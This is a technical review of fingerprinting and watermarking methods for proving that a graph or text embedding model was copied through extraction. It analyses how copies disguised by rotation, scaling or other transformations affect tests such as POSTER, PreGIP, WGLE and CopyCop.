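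The formula also uses the wrong divisor. Dividing by σ/√M tests whether the average reference model is as far from the suspect as the victim is. An accusation of theft needs evidence that s lies outside the range of individual innocent models, which is usually tested by dividing by σ√(1 + 1/M). With M = 3, this change halves every t-value. The t-value for the undisguised MobileNet surrogate falls to 15.9, with a p-value of about 0.004, and of the six surrogates only the one for MIND still meets the threshold.

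Another problem is that POSTER aligns the suspect with the victim and then reuses that alignment for the references. If the victim, the suspect and the references are innocent models whose embeddings have exactly the same shape but different orientations, alignment reduces s to zero. The references keep their own orientations, so their distances stay large, and the test flags an innocent model. A fair comparison would align the suspect with each reference separately. The references also differ from ordinary rival models. Zhang and colleagues made the text references by adding trainable layers to the victim's own embedding model, and the image references by training versions of the original with different learning rates.

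POSTER also needs many samples. With 100 images, the t-values were −11.08 and −6.39, which means that the surrogates looked further from the victims than from the references. With 200 images, they were above 17. For text, three of the four surrogates still had t-values below 4 at 1,000 samples, but all four were above 23 at 2,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater statistical significance. A more likely explanation is that the smaller samples had too few points for the sphere fit. A sphere in n dimensions needs n + 1 points, which is 129 for the image embeddings and 1,537 for the text embeddings. Both numbers fall within the ranges where the test starts to work.

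A sphere fit would need at least 257 nodes for the 256-coordinate embeddings in GrOVe's experiments, and the verification set for ACM had only 303. Graph embeddings also needn't have length 1, and if they don't, there is no sphere to fit. The Procrustes formula for scale avoids both problems, so a graph version of POSTER could use it instead, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a version.

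### Rotating a watermarked text embedding

Zhang and colleagues developed POSTER because they believe that rotation, scaling and shifting defeat the watermarks designed for text embeddings, such as EmbMarker and WET.

*Are You Copying My Model?* (Peng, Yi and colleagues, 2023) introduced EmbMarker, which uses 20 moderately common trigger words and a secret target embedding. When a text contains trigger words, the service mixes some of the target into the embedding it returns. With four triggers, the target replaces the original embedding entirely. A surrogate trained on these outputs reproduces this pattern. To test a suspect model, the owner queries it with texts made of trigger words and texts that contain none, then checks whether the first group's embeddings have higher cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) to the target. On four datasets, Peng and colleagues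 found gaps in similarity of 4 to 13 percentage points for surrogates of the watermarked model, compared with less than 1 point in either direction for surrogates of an unmarked one.

Rotating the surrogate's embeddings by R changes the similarity between an embedding e and the target t to cos(Re, t), which equals cos(e, Rᵀt). The owner is in effect testing for the target Rᵀt, which no one put into the model. In 1,536 dimensions, a random rotation makes this new target almost perpendicular to the old one. A gap that lies along the original target's direction would typically shrink by a factor of about 39 (the square root of 1,536), so a 13-point gap would fall to about a third of a point.

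Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 180-degree rotation that sends every e to −e and so reverses the gap. But one of Peng and colleagues' three measures is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of similarities have the same distribution, and it detects a reversed gap as easily as the original one.

*WET* (Shetty, Xu and Lau, 2024) multiplies each embedding by a secret matrix T and rescales the result to length 1. Because it marks every embedding, it needs no trigger words. To check a suspect model, the owner multiplies its output by the pseudoinverse of T, which undoes T, and compares the result with the original embedding by cosine similarity. Without rotation, this check had an AUC of 100% on all four text datasets.

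For example, suppose T has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). T maps the original embedding (1, 0) to (2, 1), and undoing T gives (1, 0) again, whose cosine with the original is 1. If the thief rotates (2, 1) by 90 degrees to (−1, 2), undoing T gives (−1.33, 1.67), whose cosine with the original is −0.62.

Shetty and colleagues' experiment is relevant to rotation, although they didn't design it to test that. For the models that WET should not flag, they used surrogates trained on embeddings marked with a different secret matrix. A rotated copy closely resembles these surrogates, since its embeddings are marked with RT instead of T. The perfect AUC therefore suggests that WET would reliably classify rotated copies as innocent.

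Multiplying embeddings by a positive constant doesn't affect the EmbMarker or WET tests, at least as published, because both use cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues argue that scaling works against WET because it increases the distance between the recovered embedding and the original, but WET's test doesn't measure that distance. Shifting the embeddings does affect cosine similarity, because a large enough shift makes them all point in nearly the same direction. Zhang and colleagues' arguments are purely algebraic, and they ran neither watermark test on transformed embeddings.

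An owner could align a suspect's embeddings before looking for a watermark. With EmbMarker, the owner can estimate the rotation from texts without trigger words, undo it, and then run the usual test on texts that contain trigger words. WET marks every embedding, so the owner has no unmarked embeddings to align on. Aligning an innocent model's embeddings with the victim's marked ones would make the model more likely to be mistaken for a copy.

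### Comparing shapes without aligning them

A verifier can avoid estimating the rotation by comparing quantities that rotation does not change, such as the distances between node embeddings. It can compute all these distances within each model and compare the two lists, even if the models' embeddings have different numbers of coordinates.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a widely used score of this type. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it to compare layers of neural networks. Let X and Y hold the two models' embeddings, with one row per node, after subtracting each column's average. With ‖·‖ denoting the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, the linear version is

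CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

This is equivalent to listing the dot products between all pairs of nodes in each model and measuring how well the two lists agree. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating, uniformly scaling or shifting the embeddings doesn't change it.

Suppose the victim model places nodes A, B and C at (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 8). A rotated copy has a CKA of exactly 1 with the original, and cubing the coordinates reduces it only to 0.998. CKA tolerates this distortion because node C lies far from the other two and dominates the result. An independent model that places the nodes at (2, 5), (5, 1) and (7, 7) still gets 0.86, so CKA can also be high for a model unrelated to the victim. Three nodes are too few to draw conclusions about real models.

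This is a serious concern because Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting weights. They report that it does so reliably where earlier scores fail. The similarities it finds between independently trained models are potential false positives in an ownership test.

### The price of ignoring more transformations

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score that no invertible matrix can change can't tell models apart unless there are more nodes than coordinates. This limits the use of such a score against a thief who goes beyond rotation and applies an arbitrary invertible matrix.

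If each model's node embeddings are linearly independent, it is easy to write down a matrix that turns one model's embeddings into the other's. Let X and Y hold the two sets of embeddings, with one row per node. If there are as many nodes as coordinates, the matrix is X⁻¹Y. If there are fewer nodes, one can first add rows to X and Y until both are square and invertible, then use the same formula.

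In the running example, the victim has A at (3, 4) and B at (4, 3), and the independent model has them at (2, 5) and (5, 1). The invertible map that sends (x, y) to (2x − y, (17y − 11x)/7) carries the victim's embeddings of A and B exactly onto the independent model's. Judged on these two nodes alone, the independent model looks like a disguised copy. The match fails on a third node, C, which the map sends to (4, 10) while the independent model has it at (7, 7).

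A linear fit can look good by chance even when there are slightly more nodes than coordinates. If the verifier uses linear regression to predict embeddings from pure noise, with p coordinates and n nodes, the fit still explains about p/(n − 1) of the variance on average. For 256 coordinates, that is 85% with ACM's 303 verification nodes and 7% with CoAuthor's 3,449. The verifier can avoid this problem by fitting the regression on some nodes and measuring the error on others, which would also improve the Procrustes test.

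Kornblith and colleagues raise an objection that holds however much data is available. A score that is unchanged by any invertible matrix gives every direction in the embedding space equal weight, however much the embeddings vary along it. Two models that agree only in the high-variance directions therefore get the same score as two that agree only in the low-variance ones. Extraction minimises the total distance to the victim's embeddings, so a surrogate should match the high-variance directions best. Giving the low-variance ones equal weight would weaken the evidence of copying.

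### Do independent graph models align too?

Alignment removes the rotation a thief has added, but also any rotation that separates two independently trained models. GrOVe may succeed partly because different random starting weights lead to different coordinate systems. If independent models learn similarly shaped embeddings that differ mainly in orientation, aligning them would make them look like copies.

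The embeddings of two accurate classifiers trained on the same graph will probably agree to some extent, because both models must separate the nodes by class. If there are only a few classes, a rotation may bring one model's clusters close to the other's. Kornblith and colleagues found that the embeddings of image networks with different starting weights vary along similar major directions, so the distances between examples are also similar. This is direct evidence against using pairwise distances as a fingerprint, though it comes from images.

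The closest evidence for graphs comes from Morris and colleagues, who measured geometric instability, the variation in a model's embeddings between training runs. They trained four architectures with 30 random seeds each. For every run, they centred and normalised the embeddings and averaged the similarity between linked nodes, then took the standard deviation of that average across runs. It was between 1.7% and 6.7% on Cora, a small citation graph, and between 0.7% and 3.1% on ogbn-arxiv, a much larger one. They suggest that a good and consistent model learns a fixed shape for each dataset, apart from changes such as rotation. If so, copies and independent models would be hard to tell apart after alignment.

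But their index reduces each run to a single number. If A is close to B and far from C in one run, then close to C and far from B in the next, the average similarity over the two links is the same although the shape has changed. The standard deviation can therefore be small whether or not independent models align well.

The plots in which Waheed and colleagues saw independent models' embeddings separate from the victim's can't settle the question either, because they appear to show both models' embeddings in one projection. Two sets of embeddings with the same shape but different orientations would also form separate clusters there.

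A direct answer requires aligning each independent graph model with the victim separately, then comparing the remaining distances with those of surrogates. Morris and colleagues define a suitable measure, the average cosine similarity after Procrustes alignment, but found existing measures of this kind too slow for ogbn-arxiv. They estimate that the computation needed for alignment grows with the cube of the number of nodes. The derivation above only requires decomposing H, which is a 256 by 256 matrix for embeddings with 256 coordinates, however large the graph, so the comparison would take little computation.

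## Do watermarks in graph models survive transformed embeddings?

If independently trained graph models learn similarly shaped embeddings, an owner who aligns and compares them may accuse an innocent rival. A watermark could avoid this, because the owner chooses the signal and a rival has no reason to reproduce it. Rotation defeats text watermarks that rely on a fixed direction, but a graph watermark can rely on a property that rotation preserves, such as the distance between two embeddings. The owner can still find the watermark only if the copy learned it.

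### How PreGIP marks a model

*PreGIP* (Dai, Lin and Wang, 2024) protects encoders, which are graph networks that turn a whole graph, such as a molecule, into one embedding. The owner trains the encoder on unlabelled graphs, and customers add classifiers for their own tasks. In this scenario, the thief has the encoder's weights and may train it further. The owner sees only the class labels that the thief's finished classifier returns.

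PreGIP marks a model by giving pairs of very different graphs almost the same embedding. The mark can't be a particular label, because the owner can't know which classes the thief will use. The owner generates 20 pairs of synthetic graphs, drawing node features from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training data and linking any two nodes with probability 0.2. The graphs in a pair differ by 15 nodes, so an ordinary encoder should give them different embeddings.

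During training, the owner adds a watermark loss to the usual one. For a pair with embeddings h_a and h_b, it is

‖h_a − h_b‖² + Σₖ Σᵢ max(0, m − ‖hₖ − hᵢ‖²),

where k runs over the two synthetic graphs and i over 256 randomly chosen real graphs. The first term pulls the pair together, and the second penalises a synthetic graph whose squared distance from a real one is less than m, which Dai and colleagues set to 1.

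Suppose the two synthetic graphs lie at (2, 1) and (2, 2), and a real graph lies at (2.6, 1). The first term is 1. The real graph's squared distance is 0.36 from one synthetic graph and 1.36 from the other, so the second term adds 0.64. If training moves both synthetic graphs to (1, 1.5), the loss falls to zero.

Without the second term, the encoder could satisfy the first by giving every graph the same embedding. When Dai and colleagues removed that term, or built the pairs from real graphs, downstream accuracy fell.

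Further training by the thief could separate the pairs again. To prepare for this, the owner uses T steps of gradient ascent on the watermark loss to search for the small change to the encoder's weights that would damage the watermark most. Each step is at most ε/T long, so the total change cannot exceed ε, which is 2 in the experiments. The owner then updates the encoder to reduce both the watermark loss at the damaged weights and the ordinary training loss at the current weights. A watermark that survives this search should also survive fine-tuning that moves the weights no further than ε, though gradient ascent may miss the most damaging change.

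### From close embeddings to equal labels

To test a suspect classifier, the owner submits both graphs of each pair and counts how often their labels match. A theorem by Dai and colleagues links this count to the embeddings. Suppose the classifier has weight matrices W₁, …, W_K and activation functions that never increase distances, such as ReLU or tanh. Let s be the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores on the first graph. Both graphs get the same label whenever

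‖h_a − h_b‖ < s / (2‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_K‖),

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The classifier can stretch the distance between the embeddings by at most the product of these factors, so no class score differs by as much as s/2 between the two graphs. The leading class loses less than s/2 and each rival gains less than s/2, so the leader stays ahead. With one matrix of norm 2 and a gap of 0.8, any distance below 0.2 is enough.

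This label test should survive many transformations of the embeddings. If the thief applies an invertible matrix and a shift, a refitted classifier can return exactly the same scores, and so the same labels. If the two embeddings in a pair are identical, every function maps them to the same point, even one that destroys information. Real pairs are only nearly identical, so a function that stretches the space steeply around them could still separate them.

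If a service returns only embeddings, an owner could still use the label test by training a classifier on those embeddings with their own labelled graphs. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Nandakumar and Chakrabarti report trying this.

Matching labels are weak evidence by themselves. All the downstream tasks in the PreGIP experiments have two classes, so unrelated labels would often match by chance. A classifier that wasn't built on the owner's model might also put every synthetic graph in the same class and get a perfect score. The owner therefore needs independent models for comparison.

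The table shows how well the label test separated 50 stolen classifiers from 50 independent ones. In contrastive training, the encoder learns to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same graph. In edge prediction, it learns which nodes are linked. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of pairs with matching labels for stolen classifiers and the share for independent ones.

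| Training method | Dataset | AUC, encoder unchanged | AUC, fine-tuned | Gap, unchanged | Gap, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | PROTEINS | 1.00 | 0.945 | 46.5 | 55.5 |
| Contrastive | NCI1 | 1.00 | 0.990 | 60.0 | 28.5 |
| Contrastive | FRANKENSTEIN | 1.00 | 0.895 | 79.5 | 27.5 |
| Edge prediction | PROTEINS | 1.00 | 0.875 | 31.0 | 35.0 |
| Edge prediction | NCI1 | 1.00 | 0.850 | 43.0 | 16.5 |

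The watermark reduced downstream accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points in these experiments. It was perfectly detectable while the encoder was unchanged, but fine-tuning weakened it despite the search for weight changes that would damage it.

Dai and colleagues also trained encoders on 200,000 molecules and fine-tuned them on six other molecular datasets. The AUC on these datasets ranged from 0.80 to 1.00, but each value is based on only ten stolen and ten independent classifiers. On Tox21, the gap after contrastive training was 8.1 points, which is equivalent to fewer than two of the 20 pairs. Using more pairs helps, with diminishing gains. On PROTEINS, the AUC rose from 0.55 with one pair to 0.925 with five and 1.00 with twenty.

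### Testing the embeddings directly

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti wanted to test models that return embeddings, so they replaced the label count with a ratio:

r = (mean distance within watermark pairs) / (mean distance between random pairs of graphs).

A low ratio suggests a copy of the marked model. Suppose the thief rotates every embedding by Q, multiplies it by a positive number c and adds d. The difference between two embeddings becomes

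(cQh_a + d) − (cQh_b + d) = cQ(h_a − h_b).

The shift cancels, and the rotation preserves length, so every distance is multiplied by c. This factor appears in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio, so it cancels too. Permuting the coordinates or appending zeros doesn't change the ratio either.

If the thief transforms node embeddings and the owner then combines them into graph embeddings, the argument holds when the owner averages them. If the owner adds them up instead, shifting each node embedding by d moves the embedding of an n-node graph by nd, so the difference between the embeddings of two graphs changes by 15d when one has 15 more nodes than the other.

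A general invertible matrix can change the ratio by at most a factor of σ_max/σ_min, where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest factors by which the matrix stretches vectors. For example, doubling one coordinate can at most double or halve the ratio.

Cubing has no such limit, because it stretches distances far from the origin much more than those near it. Suppose a copy places a watermark pair at (4, 4) and (4, 5) and a random pair at (1, 0) and (0, 2). The distances are 1 and 2.24, so the ratio is 0.45. Cubing each coordinate changes the distances to 61 and 8.06 and the ratio to 7.6. An independent model with a ratio of 0.9 would now look more like a copy than the real copy does.

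Normalising embeddings to unit length can lower or raise the ratio. In the same example it lowers the ratio to 0.08, which makes the copy easier to detect. But if the watermark pair lies at (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) and the random pair at (3, 4) and (6, 7), normalisation raises the ratio from 0.17 to about 22, because the watermark graphs point in different directions and were close together only because both were near the origin. In measurements by Nandakumar and Chakrabarti, rotation and translation changed none of the verdicts, while powers and normalisation changed many, which agrees with this algebra.

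### Marks that rely on other quantities

Li and Liu (2025), in *WGLE*, hide a string of bits in the edges of a graph. Their method applies to models that classify nodes and return class probabilities. For an edge between nodes u and v, the owner computes

cos(ỹ_u, ỹ_v) − cos(x_u, x_v),

where x is a node's features and ỹ is its output after the owner takes logarithms, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. A positive value stands for 1 and a negative value for 0. The owner picks 200 edges with values near zero, draws a random string of 200 bits, and fine-tunes the model until the signs spell out the string.

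Li and Liu require a model to match 75% of the bits, or 150 of 200, while an innocent model should match about half. Because the string is random, the chance that any particular innocent model reaches this threshold is below one in ten billion. This guarantee is much firmer than PreGIP's because it needs no assumption about how innocent models behave.

The logarithm recovers the classifier's raw scores up to a constant, and subtracting the mean removes that constant. Multiplying all scores by a positive number or adding the same number to each therefore doesn't change the bits. An invertible linear transformation of the embeddings doesn't change the bits either, if the refitted classifier returns the same scores.

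Applying the idea to embeddings directly would be riskier. Suppose nodes A and B have embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), with a cosine of 0.96, and features with a cosine of 0.9. The embedding cosine minus the feature cosine is +0.06, so the bit is 1. Rotation, uniform scaling and normalisation do not change the bit. But subtracting (3, 3) from both embeddings reduces their cosine to 0, and cubing reduces it to 0.72. Either change makes the difference negative and flips the bit.

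*Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception* (Li and Shen, 2025) presents InvGNN-WM, which trains a model to predict the algebraic connectivity of secret graphs. This structural property is the second-smallest eigenvalue of D − A, where A records which nodes are linked and D records how many links each node has. It equals 1 for three nodes in a line and 3 for a triangle. The owner rescales it to between 0 and 1 and assigns each secret graph the bit 1 if the rescaled value is at least one half. Verification requires a suspect model to reproduce at least 94 of 128 bits.

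Renumbering a graph's nodes doesn't change its algebraic connectivity, but this invariance gives no protection against transformed embeddings, because the owner sees only the model's prediction of the connectivity. In one version, the model has an extra output for this prediction, which a thief can delete. In the other, the owner computes a fixed weighted sum of the ordinary class scores and checks its sign.

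With two classes, that sign depends only on which class has the higher score, so each bit is just a predicted label. This applies to PROTEINS and NCI1, which Li and Shen used for their main comparisons. Transformations that a refitted classifier can undo shouldn't affect this version. But if the owner took the same weighted sum of embedding coordinates instead, a rotation would scramble the bits.

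Li and Shen describe other watermarks that use explanations. The owner ties a key to feature attributions, which estimate how much each input feature affects the model's output on a secret subgraph. Attributions for class scores stay the same if a refitted classifier exactly undoes the transformation. Attributions for embeddings could measure how far a small change in a feature moves the embedding. Rotation would preserve that distance and uniform scaling would preserve the ranking of features, but cubing could alter both.

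Explanation watermarks may not yet be reliable enough on graphs for their robustness to transformed embeddings to matter. When Li and Liu applied EaaW, an explanation watermark designed for images and text, to six graph datasets, its verification accuracy ranged from 54.7% to 98.4%. It also reduced the models' test accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on average.

A trigger-embedding watermark moves the embeddings of secret trigger inputs to a chosen place in embedding space. Rotating the embeddings defeats the test if the owner measures the triggers' similarity to a fixed target vector, as it does for text, but has no effect if the owner only checks whether the triggers lie close to one another. DeepSigns, an image watermark adapted to graphs by Dai and colleagues, gives all its trigger graphs similar embeddings. Dai and colleagues tested it through a classifier's labels, and its AUC was between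 0.60 and 0.91 with contrastive training and an unchanged encoder.

Backdoor watermarks pair a secret pattern with an unexpected label. In the version Li and Liu tested, the pattern hides 15% of a node's features and the label is class 2. Transforming the embeddings affects the watermark only if the refitted classifier stops returning that label. But if the thief's customers train classifiers for a different task, the label may no longer exist. PreGIP avoids this problem by checking only whether two labels match.

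The table compares these quantities when the thief transforms the embeddings. In every row except the last, the owner computes them directly from the embeddings. The entries follow from algebra if the scale factor is positive.

| What the owner checks | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Translation | Unit length | Cubing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of distances, as in the adapted PreGIP | same | same | same | can change | can change |
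| Sign of a cosine difference along an edge, similar to WGLE | same | same | can change | same | can change |
| Sign of a fixed weighted sum, similar to InvGNN-WM | can change | same | can change | same | can change |
| Cosine similarity to a fixed trigger embedding | can change | same | can change | same | can change |
| Label from an equivalent refitted linear classifier | same | same | same | can change | can change |

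### Does the copy learn the mark?

PreGIP's watermark graphs are synthetic, and its loss keeps their embeddings away from those of real graphs. This protects paying customers from side effects, but it also means a thief's ordinary queries may reveal little about the watermark. A copy can then imitate the victim model well on real graphs and still embed the watermark pairs far apart.

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tested this on 14 datasets. They watermarked victim models with five architectures, trained surrogate models on the victims' embeddings, and ranked surrogates and independent models by the ratio of distances. The average AUC was 0.85 for GCN, 0.81 for MixHop, 0.77 for GraphSAGE, 0.76 for ARMA and 0.65 for GIN. When they used cosine similarity instead of distance, the averages fell to between 0.25 and 0.76.

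For GIN, the average combines a distance-based AUC of 1.00 on seven datasets with 0.00 on three. An AUC of zero means that every surrogate had a higher ratio than every independent model, so reversing the verdicts would have separated them perfectly. The score may reflect something other than the watermark, such as the difference between training a model to imitate embeddings and training it on a task. Surrogates of unwatermarked victims would be a useful control, but Nandakumar and Chakrabarti don't report any.

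The samples also look small. All 70 AUC values for the distance-based score are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if each came from only 20 comparisons between a surrogate and an independent model.

The results also don't show how reliable PreGIP's original test is. Dai and colleagues designed that test for encoders stolen with their weights intact, and it uses labels from a downstream classifier. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti instead tested surrogates made by extraction and used a different score. Their version was unreliable under extraction, but the original label test might have done better or worse on the same surrogates.

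Li and Shen provide some evidence that it might do better. They used a different adaptation of PreGIP, with 64 pairs and ordinary supervised training but without the search for damaging weight changes, and trained copies on the victim's outputs for the task's training graphs. With a target false positive rate of one in a million, the test detected 61% of copies on PROTEINS and 67% on NCI1, compared with 84% and 90% of the original marked models. So a copy can pick up PreGIP's mark without being trained on the watermark graphs. But these copies had the same architecture as the victim and learned from the same graphs, which is an easier case than when a thief has different data.

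In the same comparison, the version of InvGNN-WM that uses class scores detected 74% of copies on PROTEINS and 82% on NCI1. Its secret graphs are real graphs rewired so that every node keeps its number of links. These graphs may therefore be closer to the thief's queries than PreGIP's random graphs are, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this difference. The version with an extra output failed completely because a copy trained only on the ordinary outputs has no such output to query.

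WGLE can also place the mark on the victim's real training graph. Li and Liu gave the thief 80% of that graph's nodes, without labels, and trained GraphSAGE surrogates on the victim's class probabilities. On five of six datasets, the surrogates matched between 87.2% and 92.2% of the bits, above the 75% detection threshold. On the sixth, a graph of computer products, they matched only 68.2% and escaped detection. The victim itself had matched only 87.6% on that dataset, so the mark was already weak.

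This success depends heavily on what the thief queries. The thief's data included most of the nodes whose edges might carry the mark, and a thief with a different graph might not learn it. Li and Liu acknowledge that the mark doesn't withstand extraction when the owner places it on a generated graph instead of the training graph. Marking the training graph also lowers accuracy more, by 2.1 percentage points on average compared with 0.3 for a generated graph.

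The backdoor watermark did much worse in the same experiment. Its verdicts were correct 50% of the time on all six datasets, with no false positives. If the test included equal numbers of copies and independent models, the watermark detected none of the copies.

GraphIP-Bench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, suggests this problem is common. They ran each of twelve attacks against each of twelve defences and checked whether the owner could still verify the mark on the resulting surrogate. Most watermarks that rely on triggers or altered weights could be verified almost perfectly on the protected model but lost much of their signal on the surrogates.

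The losses on the graph of computer products are worse than they look, because the graph has ten classes and a model that had never learned the mark would still return a uniformly chosen trigger label about 10% of the time. Only one of the four watermarks clearly exceeded that rate on the surrogates, at 59.2%. The benchmark doesn't include PreGIP, WGLE or InvGNN-WM, and it doesn't test whether marks survive transformed embeddings.

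## Is there a fingerprint that invertible transformations cannot change?

A copy may never learn a watermark, because the thief's queries seldom resemble the graphs that carry it. A fingerprint taken from the victim's behaviour on realistic graphs avoids that problem, but it must also survive whatever function the thief applies to the copy's output. CopyCop, Nandakumar and Chakrabarti's proposed detector, uses points where a small change in a node's features leaves the victim's embedding unchanged, because any function of that embedding is then unchanged too.

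### Points where the embedding stands still

Suppose a victim model embeds a node with features x₁ and x₂ as

h = (x₁² + x₂, x₁² − x₂).

As x₁ increases, both coordinates change at the rate 2x₁, which is 4 at the features (2, 3) and zero at (0, 3). The features (0, 3) and the direction x₁ therefore form a stationary point.

In general, a stationary point consists of a graph G with node features X, a node i, and a direction w of length 1 in feature space. Its defining property is that the slope

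∇h = lim (h(xᵢ + τw) − h(xᵢ)) / τ, as τ goes to 0,

is the zero vector. Here h is the embedding of node i, and the features of all other nodes stay fixed. Every coordinate of the embedding has to stand still at once.

The proof that a disguise can't remove these points takes one line. Let the copy return h′ = φ(h), and let J be the matrix of φ's partial derivatives at h. By the chain rule,

∇h′ = J ∇h.

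If ∇h is zero, so is ∇h′, and therefore every stationary point of the victim is also a stationary point of the copy. For the converse, Nandakumar and Chakrabarti assume that φ is locally invertible, which means that J never turns a non-zero vector into zero. If ∇h is non-zero, ∇h′ is then non-zero too, so the victim and the copy have the same stationary points.

Rotations, translations, up-projections and all invertible matrices meet this condition, as does any sequence of them. So do the exponential, arctan, tanh and sigmoid functions, whose slopes are never zero. But the first half of the proof requires only that φ is differentiable, so even a function that loses information, such as a projection to fewer dimensions, keeps all of the victim's stationary points and only adds new ones.

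### Testing for an exact copy

If thieves could imitate the victim perfectly, the test would be simple. The verifier draws T stationary points from the victim and flags the suspect only if all of them are also stationary for the suspect. This test never misses a perfect copy. Its only possible error is flagging an independent model that happens to be stationary at all T points.

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti assume that at least a share γ of the victim's stationary points are not stationary for any given independent model. One random point then fails to expose the independent model with probability at most 1 − γ, and T independent points all fail with probability at most

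(1 − γ)^T.

With γ = 0.1, the chance of a false accusation is at most 12% for 20 points and 1.5% for 40. These figures come from a bound in the theorem's proof. The bound stated in the theorem, e^(−2Tγ²), is weaker and limits the chance only to 45% for 40 points.

The guarantee depends on γ, which the verifier can't observe. If a particular rival's model shared 99% of the victim's stationary points, checking 40 of them would leave a 67% chance of a false accusation.

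### From zero slopes to small changes

Real copies are imperfect, and a verifier who can only query the suspect can't compute its slopes. CopyCop therefore takes a small step of length δ in the direction w and measures the relative change in the embedding:

q = ‖h(xᵢ + δw) − h(xᵢ)‖ / ‖h(xᵢ)‖.

Some models respond more strongly than others to every change, so the verifier also measures q at control points, where the graph, node and direction are all random. The test statistic is the ratio

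β = (average q at the victim's stationary points) / (average q at control points).

A ratio near zero suggests a copy. In the example, the query point is the stationary point (0, 3), the control point is (2, 3), and the step is 0.1 along x₁. The independent model has (x₁ − 1)² where the victim has x₁². The disguised versions rotate the embeddings by 90 degrees and multiply them by 5.

| Model | Query point, before and after | q | Control point, before and after | q | Ratio |
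|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | (3, −3), (3.01, −2.99) | 0.0033 | (7, 1), (7.41, 1.41) | 0.082 | 0.04 |
| Victim, disguised | (15, 15), (14.95, 15.05) | 0.0033 | (−5, 35), (−7.05, 37.05) | 0.082 | 0.04 |
| Independent | (4, −2), (3.81, −2.19) | 0.060 | (4, −2), (4.21, −1.79) | 0.066 | 0.90 |
| Independent, disguised | (10, 20), (10.95, 19.05) | 0.060 | (10, 20), (8.95, 21.05) | 0.066 | 0.90 |

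Rotating and scaling the embeddings changes neither ratio, because rotation preserves lengths and the scale factor cancels, as it does in PreGIP's ratio of distances. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti prove that β stays the same for every model under any combination of rotation, scaling and added zeros.

The size of the step involves a trade-off. The victim's embedding moves in proportion to δ² at a stationary point and in proportion to δ elsewhere, so β shrinks with δ. With a step of 0.01, the victim's ratio falls from 0.04 to 0.004. But a copy within a distance ε of the victim's embeddings can have quite different slopes, because extraction matches only values.

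Suppose a copy's first coordinate at the query point is 0.03 too high before the step and 0.03 too low after it, while the copy is exact at the control point. With a step of 0.1, the copy's ratio is 0.15, still far below the independent model's. With a step of 0.01, the error swamps the movement that the test measures, and the ratio rises to 1.75. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti's bound on a copy's ratio grows with the larger of ε/δ and δ. The best step δ is therefore around √ε, but the verifier doesn't know ε.

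In their experiments they replace the ratio with an average percentile, because dividing by a small number can make the ratio unstable. For each of the victim's stationary points, they compute the percentage of control points at which the suspect's q is smaller than at that stationary point. If five control points have q values of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, a stationary point with q = 0.0033 scores 0 and one with q = 0.060 scores 60. Copies should average close to 0. Independent models should average about 50 if their q values at the victim's stationary points are similar to those at the control points. The theorems concern the ratio, so they support the percentile version only by analogy.

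The verifier needs a threshold to compare the ratio with, and the recommended threshold in theory is γ/2. An independent model's ratio can't fall much below γ, so Nandakumar and Chakrabarti suggest training several independent models on the victim's data and using their ratios as an upper bound on γ. In the example, the ratio of 0.90 would give a threshold of 0.45. But γ could be lower than its upper bound, so this threshold may be too high and flag innocent models. It would flag another independent model with a ratio of 0.3, for example.

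### Finding the points

The verifier starts with a random graph, node and direction, then adjusts the node features X to minimise

‖∇h‖ / ‖h‖ + λ ‖X − X₀‖ / ‖X₀‖,

where X₀ holds the original features. The first term favours points where the embedding barely responds. The second keeps the features close to those of a real graph. If the search in the example starts at (2, 3), the first term is 0.8. Moving to (0, 3) reduces it to zero and adds 0.55λ, so with λ = 0.01 the total drops from 0.8 to about 0.006.

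Nandakumar and Chakrabarti use a solver that doesn't need gradients. On a large graph, it only has to adjust the features of the chosen node and its surroundings. Detection hardly depends on λ, except for victim models with the ARMA architecture, where λ = 0.01 works best.

The control points help avoid mistaking an independently trained model for a copy, because the search changes only the features. Many models may barely respond to a particular feature, or to any feature change at a node with hundreds of neighbours, but such directions and nodes should appear equally often among the control points. The controls don't help if independently trained models stop responding to feature changes at the same feature values.

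Exact stationary points may not always exist. The slope has one component per embedding coordinate, and the search must bring them all to zero by adjusting the available features. The graphs that Nandakumar and Chakrabarti built from MNIST digits have about 70 nodes with two features each, giving about 140 adjustable numbers for 8 embedding coordinates. Molecules in the QM9 dataset have about ten atoms with three features each, giving only about 30 numbers for 64 coordinates, so a smooth model would generally have no exact stationary points on these molecules. CopyCop still separated copies from independent models perfectly on QM9 for four of five victim architectures, which suggests that nearly stationary points are good enough.

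Some features, such as word counts, are whole numbers and can't be changed in small steps. For these, CopyCop raises one randomly chosen feature by 1 and searches for graphs on which this leaves the embedding nearly unchanged. An exact match would be a better fingerprint than a stationary point, because any function of the embedding would then give the same output for both inputs. Near matches are riskier. In the example, a step of 1 along x₁ gives both the victim and the independent model a ratio of 0.33, so the test can't distinguish them. In the experiments, however, CopyCop's average AUC was 0.96 on the three datasets with integer features, compared with 0.95 on the other eleven.

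The verifier can generate new points for every test, so a leaked set doesn't compromise later tests. On Citeseer, the features of 25 stationary points were nearly orthogonal to one another, which indicates that the search doesn't keep returning to the same point.

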